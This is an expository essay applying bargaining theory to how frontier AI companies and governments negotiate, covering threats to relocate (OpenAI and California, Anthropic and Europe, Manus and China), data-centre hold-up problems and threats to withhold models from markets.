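# Fallback positions of frontier AI companies and governments bargaining with each other

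## What a fallback is and how it shapes a bargain

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They bargain with governments almost continuously. Sometimes the two sides negotiate directly, over a contract or a permit for a data centre. Much of the bargaining is tacit. A company lobbies against a bill, a regulator opens an inquiry, and each side adjusts to what it expects the other to do.

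Companies want a country's customers, electricity, permits and government contracts, and rules that leave them room to work. Governments want to use the models, some assurance that the models are safe, tax revenue, and influence over a technology with military uses. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways each side can help or harm the other. A state can offer subsidies, research money and priority access to chips and energy, but it can also bring antitrust cases, restrict exports or cut a company off from a state-backed power grid. A company can raise productivity and equip the military, but it can also resist regulation or threaten to move away. The paper does not test how well these moves work, but it supports treating the relationship as a bargain rather than a pure fight. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) defines a bargaining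 situation as one where the players share an interest in cooperating but disagree about how.

### The terms

In an invented case, a ministry wants a company's best model for its own offices and wants to test new models before release. The company wants the contract and a permit for a data centre.

Each side's *fallback* is what it gets if the two reach no deal. Here the company would go on selling to private customers, and the ministry would make do with an older model. Game theorists call the pair of fallbacks the disagreement point. A fallback applies without anyone choosing it, whereas an *outside option* is a specific alternative that a party can take up by leaving the talks for good. For example, a second country might have offered the company a site with power already connected.

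A *threat* is a declared intention to make the other side's fallback worse, usually in a way that also hurts the side making the threat. The ministry might announce that it will bar the company from every government contract if there is no deal. The threat is *credible* if, after a refusal, the ministry would have a reason to carry it out and the legal and practical means to do so. If the ministry's tax system runs on the company's software and no statute allows a ban, it has neither the reason nor the means.

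The *surplus* is the value a deal creates beyond the sum of the two fallbacks. If the deal is worth 100 and the two fallbacks are worth 50 together, the surplus is 50, and the parties bargain only over how to divide it. *Replaceability* is how much of a deal's value a government could get from a rival company's model, or a company could get from another government. Suppose a ministry is bargaining with one company, and a rival's model could do nine-tenths of the work at the same price. The ministry's fallback is then high, and a deal with the first company adds little.

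### Splitting the surplus

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the standard account of how fallbacks affect a bargain. Nash assumed two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and set four conditions that any sensible outcome should meet. No other available deal should be better for both parties. Parties in symmetrical positions should gain equally. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice. Changing the units used to measure either side's satisfaction should not change it either. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

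The rule becomes very simple when the parties can pass money between them and each values money in proportion to the amount. Let V be the value of the deal, f the company's fallback, g the government's fallback and x the company's share. The rule picks the x that maximizes (x − f)(V − x − g). Setting the derivative to zero gives V − x − g = x − f, meaning that both sides gain the same amount, and so

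x = (V + f − g)/2.

With V = 100, f = 20 and g = 30, the company gets 45 and the government 55. Each ends up 25 above its fallback.

Because f and g enter with equal weight and opposite signs, a party gains half a unit in the deal for each unit added to its own fallback or taken off the other side's. This makes threats attractive. Suppose the government prepares a sanction that would cut the company's fallback from 20 to 0 and the government's own from 30 to 25. The company now gets 37.5 and the government 62.5. The surplus has risen from 50 to 75, but only because failure has become worse. In general, a threat moves the split by half the difference between the reduction in the target's fallback and the reduction in the threatener's own, here (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5. If the sanction also reduced the government's fallback by 20, the split would not change.

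Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other without consent, so it does not strictly cover this case. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the model to threats. As *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains, each side in the extended model first binds itself to what it will do if talks fail, and the two then bargain from the fallbacks that those threats create. The model always yields a single division. In it, threats can cancel each other out. If the company answers the sanction by threatening, say, to withdraw a service, which would leave the government 20 worse off and the company 5 worse off, the fallbacks become −5 for the company and 5 for the government. The formula then gives the company 45 and the government 55, as it did before either side made a threat. Neither side has gained from threatening, but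 a breakdown would now leave them with a combined 0 instead of 50.

The even division of the surplus also depends on the two sides being equally able to wait. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that a more realistic process, in which the parties take turns making offers, approaches Nash's outcome as the pressure to settle becomes very small. If impatience is the only pressure, shares depend on relative patience. A company that discounts the future at 20% a year, facing a government that discounts it at 10%, gets about a third of the surplus when offers follow each other quickly. It isn't obvious which side is more patient in AI, since a company may be spending heavily ahead of its revenue and a government may have an election coming.

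### When an alternative changes nothing

An alternative often has no effect on the price, though the formula assumes it always does. In Muthoo's example, an owner values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000. If they are equally patient and there is no other buyer, they settle at £60,000. A second buyer's fixed offer of £59,000 doesn't change that price, because the first buyer knows the owner would not turn down £60,000 to take £59,000. If the fixed offer is £63,000, the first buyer has to match it, but needs to pay at most a penny more.

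Economists call this the outside option principle. Apply it to the company and the government. If talks would otherwise end at 50 each, outside options worth 20 and 30 change nothing, because leaving would be irrational for both. The split stays at 50–50, where the formula gave 45–55. The two models differ more sharply over the sanction:

| Company's alternative | Government's alternative | Split if these are fallbacks (company–government) | Split if these are outside options (company–government) |
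| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 45–55 | 50–50 |
| 0 | 25 | 37.5–62.5 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 30 | 65–35 | 60–40 |
| 60 | 60 | no deal | no deal |

So a sanction that wrecks an alternative the company was never going to use is worth nothing to the government.

Which column applies depends on what the parties receive while they disagree. Binmore and colleagues' survey distinguishes three ways talks can fail. The parties can haggle indefinitely, an outside event can end the talks, or one party can walk out. The fallbacks in the formula are what the parties receive during a long impasse or after an outside event ends the talks. What a party would receive by walking out matters only if it is better than the deal that party would otherwise get. For wage bargaining during a strike, Binmore and colleagues take the fallbacks to be what each side receives while the strike lasts.

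The survey also gives a formula for mixed cases. Suppose a party gets nothing during the impasse and would get b if an outside event ended the talks. If such events arrive at a rate λ per year and the party discounts the future at a rate ρ, its effective fallback is λb/(λ + ρ). With b = 30 and both rates at 10%, the effective fallback is 15. A fallback that the party reaches only after a long wait is therefore worth much less than its face value.

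In AI bargains, the practical test is whether something affects a party during the dispute or only after it gives up on a deal. If a government suspends a licence on the first day of a dispute and the company loses revenue every week until they settle, the loss lowers the company's fallback and the formula applies. A site in another country, which the company can use only by giving up on this one, is an outside option. Many real measures will have elements of both.

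Laboratory evidence on the outside option principle is mixed. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complained that economists had often put outside options into Nash's formula without thinking, and found that the outside option principle predicted deals well compared with that approach. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options, delay costs, the chance of sudden termination and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory allows, and many outcomes wasted part of the surplus. Still, where the predictions differed, behaviour differed in the same direction. The theory therefore seems better at predicting which way a change in fallbacks will move a deal than how far.

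### What makes a threat credible

The sanction in the earlier example leaves the government 5 worse off. If the company refuses to give way, the government keeps its fallback of 30 by doing nothing and gets 25 by imposing the sanction. At that point it has no reason to act, and a company that sees this can ignore the threat.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made this problem central to the study of bargaining. Sometimes a party making a threat is only telling the other side what it would want to do anyway if refused. A government that would switch to a cheaper rival, for example, only needs the other side to understand that. In other cases, a party threatens an act that would hurt both sides and that it would not want to carry out either before or after the refusal. Such a threat works only if the party can visibly change its own incentives so that it would have to follow through.

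The first thing to check about a threat is therefore how much carrying it out would hurt the party making it. The size of the punishment matters less than one might think. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a million dollars. They settle on a bribe of half a million however harsh the legal penalty is, because both know that the policeman gets nothing by reporting the theft. Schelling adds that a deterrent threat can be too large only in that its size may make it unbelievable. A government might not be believed, for example, if it threatened to shut down a company whose models run in the government's own hospitals.

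The effect of a threatened sanction also depends on the government's legal power to impose it. If a minister announces a measure that no statute allows or that a court will probably suspend, the company's lawyers will give it less weight. If there is a 50% chance that a court will strike the sanction down at once, its expected effect is halved, so f falls to 10 and g to 27.5. The company then gets 41.25, halfway between the 45 it gets without a sanction and the 37.5 it gets when the sanction is certain.

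Reputation can make it worthwhile to carry out a threat that hurts the party making it. A government that negotiates with several AI companies, or with one company many times, can argue that backing down once would weaken its position in its other talks. In the running example, imposing the sanction leaves the government 5 worse off, but it gains 7.5 if doing so makes the threat believable in just one later negotiation of the same kind. The same reasoning applies to a company that deals with many governments, but not to a party with only one negotiation ahead of it.

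A party can also strengthen its position by making it harder for itself to concede. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third person, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. He can then truthfully refuse to pay more. Similarly, an executive has a firm position if it negotiates under a law it cannot change in time, as does a politician who has publicly promised to make no concessions. Muthoo argues that bargaining power grows with how much a party would lose by backing down, so being less able to concede can be an advantage. But such commitments can be undone. The seller can pay the third person a little to cancel the bet, and a company can persuade a legislature to amend the law.

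The target of a threat also has defences. Schelling thinks the best is to act before the threat arrives, since a government cannot deter a company from publishing a model that is already public. Another is to keep the agenda narrow. Schelling describes tariff talks about cheese and cars in which one side would like to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other side's negotiators have no authority to discuss anything else, the threat cannot work in those talks. Governments hold many unrelated powers over AI companies, from permits to antitrust, so which issues may be linked in a negotiation is likely to matter a good deal.

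### Why talks break down

In the models so far, each side knows everything about the other, and they settle at once. Real parties hide their fallbacks, because a company with a poor alternative would like to appear to have a good one.

A small example shows how this can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer. The deal is again worth 100 and the government's fallback is 30, but the government does not know whether the company's fallback is 20 or 50, and thinks each equally likely. It makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it offers 50, the company accepts either way and the government keeps 50. If it offers 20, a company with a fallback of 20 accepts and the government keeps 80, but a company with a fallback of 50 refuses and the government gets only 30. Offering 20 brings the government 55 on average, so it makes that offer. Half the time the company refuses, and the two sides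 together lose the 20 that a deal would have added to their fallbacks.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* applies a similar model to military threats and reaches two counterintuitive conclusions. A stronger coercer makes riskier demands and so may fail more often. Coercion is more likely to succeed against a target that the coercer believes to be resolute, because the coercer then asks for less. Both conclusions carry over to the example. If the government's fallback rises from 30 to 45, the tough offer is worth making whenever the chance of facing a weak company exceeds one in seven, rather than two in five. Sechser's opening case is Stalin's demand for Finnish territory in 1939. Soviet negotiators spent months probing how much Finland would give up but misjudged it, and the war that followed may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers. The analogy with AI has limits, since a company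 and a government whose talks break down can usually resume them the following month.

A party cannot prove that its fallback is strong just by saying so, because a party with a weak fallback can make the same claim. Accepting a costly delay is sometimes enough to prove it. In Muthoo's account of strikes, a firm with high revenue would rather pay a high wage than lose production, so a firm that sits through a long strike shows that its revenue is low. Similarly, a company that lets a large contract lapse signals that it has good alternatives. There are less expensive ways to prove the point, such as opening the accounts, but a party with something to hide will not volunteer to use them.

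*Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) describes two routes to costly conflict between rational parties: hidden information, and a party's possible inability to commit to keeping a bargain that both would prefer. A government that promises light rules in exchange for early access to models cannot easily bind its successor, and a company that promises access to models it has not yet built is asking for similar trust.

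Commitment tactics can also prevent a deal. If a minister has publicly ruled out any deal without safety testing and a chief executive has publicly ruled out any deal with it, each may find backing down worse than reaching no agreement. Binmore and colleagues' survey describes a model by Vincent Crawford in which increasing the penalty for abandoning a commitment does not always make an impasse less likely.

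### Where two parties are too few

The theory described above covers one company facing one government, and it becomes much less precise when a third party joins. The survey gives an example, due to Avner Shaked, in which three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake. If they are reasonably patient, any division can be a stable outcome. Results also depend on who can talk to whom. Suppose two governments compete for one data centre, worth 150 to one of them and 100 to the other. If both hear every offer, the company can get a price of about 100. If it has to deal with them one at a time, it gets about 75, the same as if the second government did not exist. A rival bidder therefore doesn't guarantee a better price, though how close rivals change the shares in practice is a larger question.

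Both sides can also spend money before bargaining to improve their fallbacks. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) includes that effort in a model of conflict. It explicitly treats each side as a single actor and leaves out internal politics.

Treating a government as a single party ignores divisions that can seriously affect bargaining over AI. The defence ministry may want a company's model while the trade ministry is threatening to restrict the company's exports. A court can suspend what either ministry has done, and a legislature can change the powers of both. Division can strengthen a government's position when its negotiators can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing less. It can also undermine a threat if the company knows that one agency will quietly keep buying from it whatever another agency announces. Doubts about whether a government will follow through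 weaken its promises too. A company that expects the next legislature to undo a favourable rule will give up less to get it. Companies have their own divisions, between investors, managers and staff who could leave for a competitor.

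## Threats to relocate

Relocation is an outside option, so a threat to relocate should improve a company's terms only if the company would be better off moving than accepting the deal it would otherwise get. Whether it would be better off depends on how much of its current government's power it would escape by moving, and on whether that government would let it leave.

Four things can move: the company's legal seat, its staff, its computing hardware, and its models with the know-how behind them.

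Moving a company's legal seat is mostly paperwork. It changes which company law applies and often some taxes, but many government powers don't depend on where the seat is. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell. It could review the deal because both companies had sales in Europe. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, cites the case to show that a regulator can exercise power over a company that does business in the regulator's market, whatever the company's nationality.

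Moving staff puts them out of reach of local courts and police, at least until they travel back. Moving hardware stops the home government from seizing it or cutting off its electricity. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, and the makers of new ones depend on American technology. Models are files, and a government can't recall a copy once it is abroad, so moving them is the hardest step to reverse. The copy is worth little, though, without chips to run it and people who can improve it. A company that wants to escape a government's power completely has to move its staff, hardware and models.

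### Leaving California

Moving within the United States is fairly easy, since states cannot impose export controls on each other. OpenAI reportedly considered leaving California in 2025. It had started as a nonprofit and wanted to put a new for-profit company at the centre of its structure, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could each sue or set conditions. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, company leaders discussed leaving if California put regulatory obstacles in the way. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. OpenAI never publicly declared an intention to leave, and California learned of the internal discussions through the press.

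Leaving California would probably have achieved little for OpenAI. The state's attorney general supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. To escape this oversight, OpenAI would have had to move its staff and property as well as its headquarters, and the state could still have sued over what the nonprofit had built up there. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, was also reviewing the restructuring, and its review lasted more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI was also in a hurry, because investors could pull out if the restructuring failed.

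The two sides settled in October 2025, in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The state agreed not to object. In return, the nonprofit keeps control of the for-profit company, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of models. OpenAI also agreed to keep both headquarters in California, subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. The nonprofit can consent to moving a headquarters out of the state after giving 21 days' notice. These terms are looser than the pledge to remain that CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described.

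It's hard to tell whether the talk of leaving improved OpenAI's terms. OpenAI had conceded nonprofit control in May, before the report appeared. Still, the headquarters promise is the first term in the memorandum, which also mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. California seems to have cared about keeping the company, and OpenAI may have received some credit for promising to stay when it would have stayed anyway.

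### Leaving the United States

A move abroad could remove much more of a government's power over a company, which gives the government more reason to prevent it. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the executive branch could easily block such a move and probably would. According to the essay, a company that wanted to escape American leverage entirely could not keep renting from American cloud providers, so it would need to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it.

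Chips are the easiest part of a relocation for the US government to stop. The Export Administration Regulations already cover AI chips, and moving a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. The president can change what the regulations cover without going to Congress. Redwood argues that smuggling is not a realistic way around the regulations because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time. A frontier company would need to move millions out of data centres that the government can easily watch.

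This premise looks sound for chips already in the United States, but weaker for chips that have never been there. The government has rescinded a Biden administration rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing in the country, so a company can build its next data centre anywhere abroad that export rules allow the chips to be shipped.

Redwood relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to argue that the president could also stop transfers of funds and model weights. The act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve such transactions.

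A court challenge would probably have its best chance here. A company moving to Canada to escape its own government is not an obvious foreign threat, and Redwood's argument depends on courts continuing to read "foreign threat" broadly. A court has already ruled against President Trump's tariffs. Redwood replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas a ban on a transaction is an absolute restriction. The distinction is reasonable, but no court has applied it to a departing AI company.

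TikTok's history suggests how such a case might go. In August 2020, as Chambers recounts, President Trump used the emergency act to try to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. His successor revoked the order in 2021. A law that Congress passed in 2024 and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in January 2025 finally forced ByteDance to give up control. An AI company might likewise defeat or outlast an emergency order, but delay suited TikTok because it could keep operating while it fought. A company trying to leave would need to get its chips out before an appeal court or Congress stepped in, so an early win in court might not be enough.

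Redwood Research thinks a company that abandoned its American assets would lose its competitive position unless it were already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. Redwood has not found good estimates of where each frontier company's computing is, but *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma 2026) puts the American share of the world's frontier AI computing at roughly three-quarters. Even a contract with a foreign supplier may not put the hardware abroad. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc 2026) describes a six-year agreement with a London firm for capacity in West Virginia.

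Finance similarly limits a company's ability to relocate. A company cut off by the US government would lose its American investors and bank accounts, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse it. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 listing in New York, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), and it isn't clear that a company in a fight with the US government could raise that much anywhere.

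Foreign data centres only partly shield an AI company from US control. If an American cloud provider owns the site, it is subject to US law. If a foreign firm owns it, Washington can press chip makers to stop supplying the company, because they need American equipment and software. Chips already installed would keep working, so the company would have perhaps a few years before it fell badly behind. Foreign sites also give little protection to a company that is still American. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off for everyone outside the United States, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

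Redwood's last premise is that Washington would have the political will to use these powers. This is a prediction, since no frontier company has tried to leave. As evidence, Redwood cites the 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats AI dominance as a national security matter, and the government's purchase of a tenth of the chip maker Intel. It also cites past US pressure on allies over chip exports to China and sanctions on Iran. Washington's recent leniency about selling chips abroad is weak evidence against the premise, because those sales leave profits and jobs in the United States and the departure of a frontier company would not.

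A simpler reason to expect a government to block a departure is that it would keep the company and lose little, unless key staff resigned in protest. The threat to block is therefore unlike Schelling's hard cases, in which the party making the threat would rather not carry it out. Even an administration that had just quarrelled with a company might fight to keep it. The June order came only months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's services, so hostility to the company clearly did not make Washington indifferent to who could use its models.

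Redwood's argument fits a gradual move least well, because much of it relies on the shock of an announced departure, which Redwood compares to the arms maker Lockheed Martin moving to Canada. A company could instead open offices and build data centres abroad, and let its American share shrink. Redwood expects a backlash to this as well, but that seems less certain, because each step would look like ordinary growth. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are taking record amounts of office space in London. But gradual steps would not free a company from US control until it also moved its seat, its finances and its most valuable models. Those last steps would be visible, and Washington could still block them.

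A threat to relocate matters only if the company is likely enough to keep its chips and finance when it moves. Suppose staying is worth 50 to the company, relocating with those assets is worth 70, and relocating without them is worth 10. Moving is then better only if the chance of keeping them is above two-thirds. Even allowing for the doubts about courts and gradual moves, the chance seems well below that. Redwood concludes that companies cannot use relocation as leverage, and this looks right for the next few years, at least against a federal government that believes the same thing.

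### European offers to Anthropic

In March 2026, after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the German Social Democrat Matthias Mieves proposed encouraging the company to relocate by offering it a base in a major European city, such as Berlin, Paris or Munich. DW's *AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a group of European investors, including pension funds, and a guarantee of partnership from the European Commission and leading European countries. Daniel Abbou, who heads a German AI industry association, liked the idea but thought it unrealistic. Anthropic's main investors included Amazon and Google, and he feared that a move would endanger its contracts and access to cash. Mieves also thought the plan was unlikely to succeed.

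City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* describes proposals from Britain's science ministry, backed by the prime minister's office, that stopped short of relocation and ranged from a larger London office to a dual stock-market listing. Someone familiar with the discussions called a dual listing aspirational and unlikely, according to a Financial Times report cited by PYMNTS. Anthropic did expand in London, but the British offer may have had little effect, since OpenAI was also expanding there without a similar dispute with Washington. When Anthropic went public, it chose Nasdaq and appointed an investment platform to reach British investors, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*.

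In late June, after the export order had cut off European users, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission suggesting that the bloc explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the EU. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or something looser. The Commission had not publicly replied when The Next Web reported the letter on 29 June. The US government lifted the restriction within weeks.

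None of these offers has led Anthropic to relocate. They mostly covered its legal seat, offices and some capital, but the company depends on American chips, cloud providers and investors. Toma argues that a government needs to control only one critical link to keep its influence, so a company with a European headquarters could still be vulnerable to Washington. To change Anthropic's bargaining position, a European offer would probably have to include a large supply of computing power that the United States could not interrupt, which no European government has.

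### Manus: a company that did leave

Manus, a start-up founded in China, tried to relocate gradually. It makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, notes that Manus runs on Western models instead of building its own. It therefore had no need to move a large stock of training chips, which made it far easier to relocate than a frontier company. A company in Beijing developed the early version of the agent, and the founders set up a Singapore company around 2023. In mid-2025, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, they closed the Chinese offices. About 40 of the roughly 120 employees in China moved to Singapore, and the company laid off the rest.

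The move seemed to work at first. It got Manus around American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal the press valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules. On 27 April 2026 China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this is the first completed deal that China has ordered unwound under its security review rules for foreign investment.

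The agency gave no reasons, so its legal basis for applying the review to a Singapore company has to be inferred. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly", and the order refers to the acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company. Chambers infers that regulators treated Manus as one continuing technology project, regardless of where it was registered, because its research, team and founders all came from China. As of early 2025, the founder still owned 28% of the original Beijing company. Security review decisions are final under Chinese law, so the parties could not appeal.

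Beijing may also have had leverage over individuals. AFP's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) mentions media reports that the authorities had restricted two co-founders from leaving China. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave but imposed no formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If even the milder account is true, the founders' move to Singapore no longer protected them once they returned to China.

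Meta complied. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reports that Meta had walled off its data from Manus by June and that the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus said it would resume independent operations. Relocation had given Manus foreign capital and a business outside China, but the founders could not complete a sale to an American buyer. Beijing did not publicly intervene while Manus was only operating from Singapore, but it acted when control was about to pass to Meta.

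China then made it harder for others to follow. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) describes outbound investment rules, in effect since July, that are intended to restrict deals like this one. Exit rules in effect from 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country in cases involving risks to industrial and technological security (IANS, *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’*, 2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The draft would restrict transfers of ownership and changes of control involving foreigners, but not ordinary overseas use of Chinese AI products (荣, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026). It would cover models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten. Technology already in the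 public domain, including models with published weights, would be exempt, presumably because its release can't be undone.

The Manus case supports Redwood's view that a state will act beyond its borders to keep AI it considers its own. It is weaker evidence about the legal position in the United States, where a company could demand reasons and go to court. But the US government has power over chips and international banking that the Chinese government lacks.

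### Data centres and the obsolescing bargain

A company that cannot move what it has already built can still decide where to build next. Raymond Vernon's obsolescing bargain, from 1971, is the standard theory of how this affects bargaining. Before a multinational invests, it can choose among countries, so a host government has to offer good terms. Once the mine or factory exists, the government can raise taxes, add conditions, or even expropriate it. The company may accept much worse terms before it leaves.

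Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and will earn $15 billion over its life, after running costs. Ignoring interest, the host can demand at most $5 billion before construction, or the company will not build. Once the site is finished, the company's alternative to operating it is to strip out the chips and sell them, say for $4 billion. The host can then take up to $11 billion before the company would do better to leave, even though the company would lose $6 billion overall at that limit. This is known as the hold-up problem, and a company that expects it may decide not to build.

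Companies have historically fared much better than the theory predicts. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the theory fits the nationalizations of mines and oil fields in the 1970s, but that tests on manufacturers and developed countries gave it much weaker support. Even in mining, preparation mattered. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. Companies that kept supplying new technology also did better, because a host country that seized their factories would have lost access to later technology.

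Data centres are like mines in that the building and its grid connection can't move, and like high-tech factories in that the chips lose value quickly and someone has to keep replacing them. A government that imposes harsh terms on a finished site gets the current generation of chips but may not get the next. Companies can also rent data centres. In the Nscale deal, Nscale is responsible for the building, though Anthropic has still committed $45 billion over six years. American companies that put most of their data centres in the United States have also made themselves easier for Washington to pressure, which strengthens Redwood's case.

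A company's main defence is a threat to cancel or pause future investment. Oil companies used it against Canada's National Energy Program. They moved drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and enlisted the US government, and according to one study that Eden and colleagues cite, they defeated the programme. An AI company could make the same threat over a planned data centre, and the threat would be credible if another site had power and permits ready. Without such a site, pausing would leave the company short of computing power while its rivals expanded, so the host would have good reason to doubt the threat. The company is in the worst position when a project is half-finished, because it has spent much of the money but has not yet earned any revenue.

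A government's growing dependence on AI could reverse the usual shift in power from companies to governments. Eden and colleagues also describe a precedent in Mexico's car industry. The government was strongest when foreign car makers were seeking entry. The car makers gained bargaining power after they had become part of the Mexican economy and formed close ties with local firms. A government that runs its tax office or hospitals on one company's models would similarly have much to lose from a dispute with that company, even if it could seize every data centre on its territory.

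A government's dependence on a model gives leverage to whoever can cut off access, which isn't always the company. In June 2026 Europe's dependence on Anthropic gave Washington leverage, and the European Commission negotiated with the US government to restore access. Dependence also gives governments a reason to seek a more secure supply, as Austria did when it proposed bringing Anthropic into the EU, or to support a domestic supplier such as France's Mistral. Dependence therefore probably strengthens a company's position most where the government has no close substitute for its models and no other government can order the company to cut off access.

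## Threats to withhold models or leave a market

A frontier company that cannot realistically move abroad can still leave a country's market by blocking users there and no longer billing them. This takes days and doesn't require moving chips or staff across a border, and the company can return just as quickly. A government therefore has little reason to doubt that the company could leave, but it can doubt that the company would want to.

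### Forms of withholding

Companies rarely leave a market entirely and more often launch late. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Google began showing AI-written answers above its American search results in May 2024 and then expanded the feature to more than 100 countries, while Europeans still saw the traditional list of links. A late launch costs a company a few months of sales in one market, so threatening one is more believable than threatening to exit, but it is also a weaker threat.

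A company can also offer a reduced or altered product. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that X agreed never to train its Grok model on EU users' public posts after Ireland's data protection regulator took the company to court. Grok remained available to Europeans.

An even narrower option is for the company to keep selling in the country but refuse a particular buyer or use, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms on weapons and surveillance.

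In a restricted release for safety, a company gives a model only to selected organizations, both at home and abroad, because it thinks general release would be dangerous. The reason a foreign government lacks access affects what it can do about it. For example, clarifying a privacy law may let a delayed launch go ahead, but it will not shorten a safety restriction.

### Telling a threat from a response to cost

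CEPA reports that many European policymakers believe American companies delay products to undermine EU rules, while the companies say they are being prudent. Outsiders can't observe the motive, but they can check several kinds of evidence about it.

The most useful check on a threat to withhold a product is whether withholding it would make financial sense even if no official noticed. If a launch would earn €50 million in a year, and the legal work and expected fines would cost €80 million, the company saves €30 million by holding the product back. In Schelling's terms, the company is only telling the government what it would do anyway. If complying would cost €20 million, the company loses €30 million by holding the product back, so it must be hoping to gain something else, such as a change in the rule.

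Outsiders rarely have those figures, so they rely on indirect signs. An announcement made while a bill can still be amended looks more like bargaining than a quiet delay does under a law that has applied for years. Other signs are whether the withheld product is the one the rule makes expensive, whether the company launches in countries with similar laws, and whether rivals with similar products manage to comply. If the company later relents, it also matters whether it had received legal guidance or a political concession.

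These signs often conflict. In the normal case, a company probably has a real compliance problem and also publicizes it to get the law changed.

### OpenAI's warning to the EU

In May 2023, EU lawmakers had just agreed on a draft of the AI Act that covered generative AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was touring European capitals after months of urging governments to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash*. On 24 May he said the draft would be "overregulating". He told the Financial Times that OpenAI would try to comply, but if it could not, "we will cease operations". Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the internal market, replied that the rules protected citizens and could not be bargained over. On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to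 quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

The timing suggests bargaining, since the text could still change and Altman said he had heard it would be "pulled back". But his statement was conditional on OpenAI being unable to comply, which nobody could yet know, so it was closer to a warning than a firm threat. OpenAI had also done nothing to make backing down difficult. It could withdraw the warning with a tweet, and leaving would have meant losing its European customers to competitors.

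The EU institutions agreed on the law in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. It kept duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are those large enough to affect the whole EU market. OpenAI stayed in the EU and in 2025 signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral.

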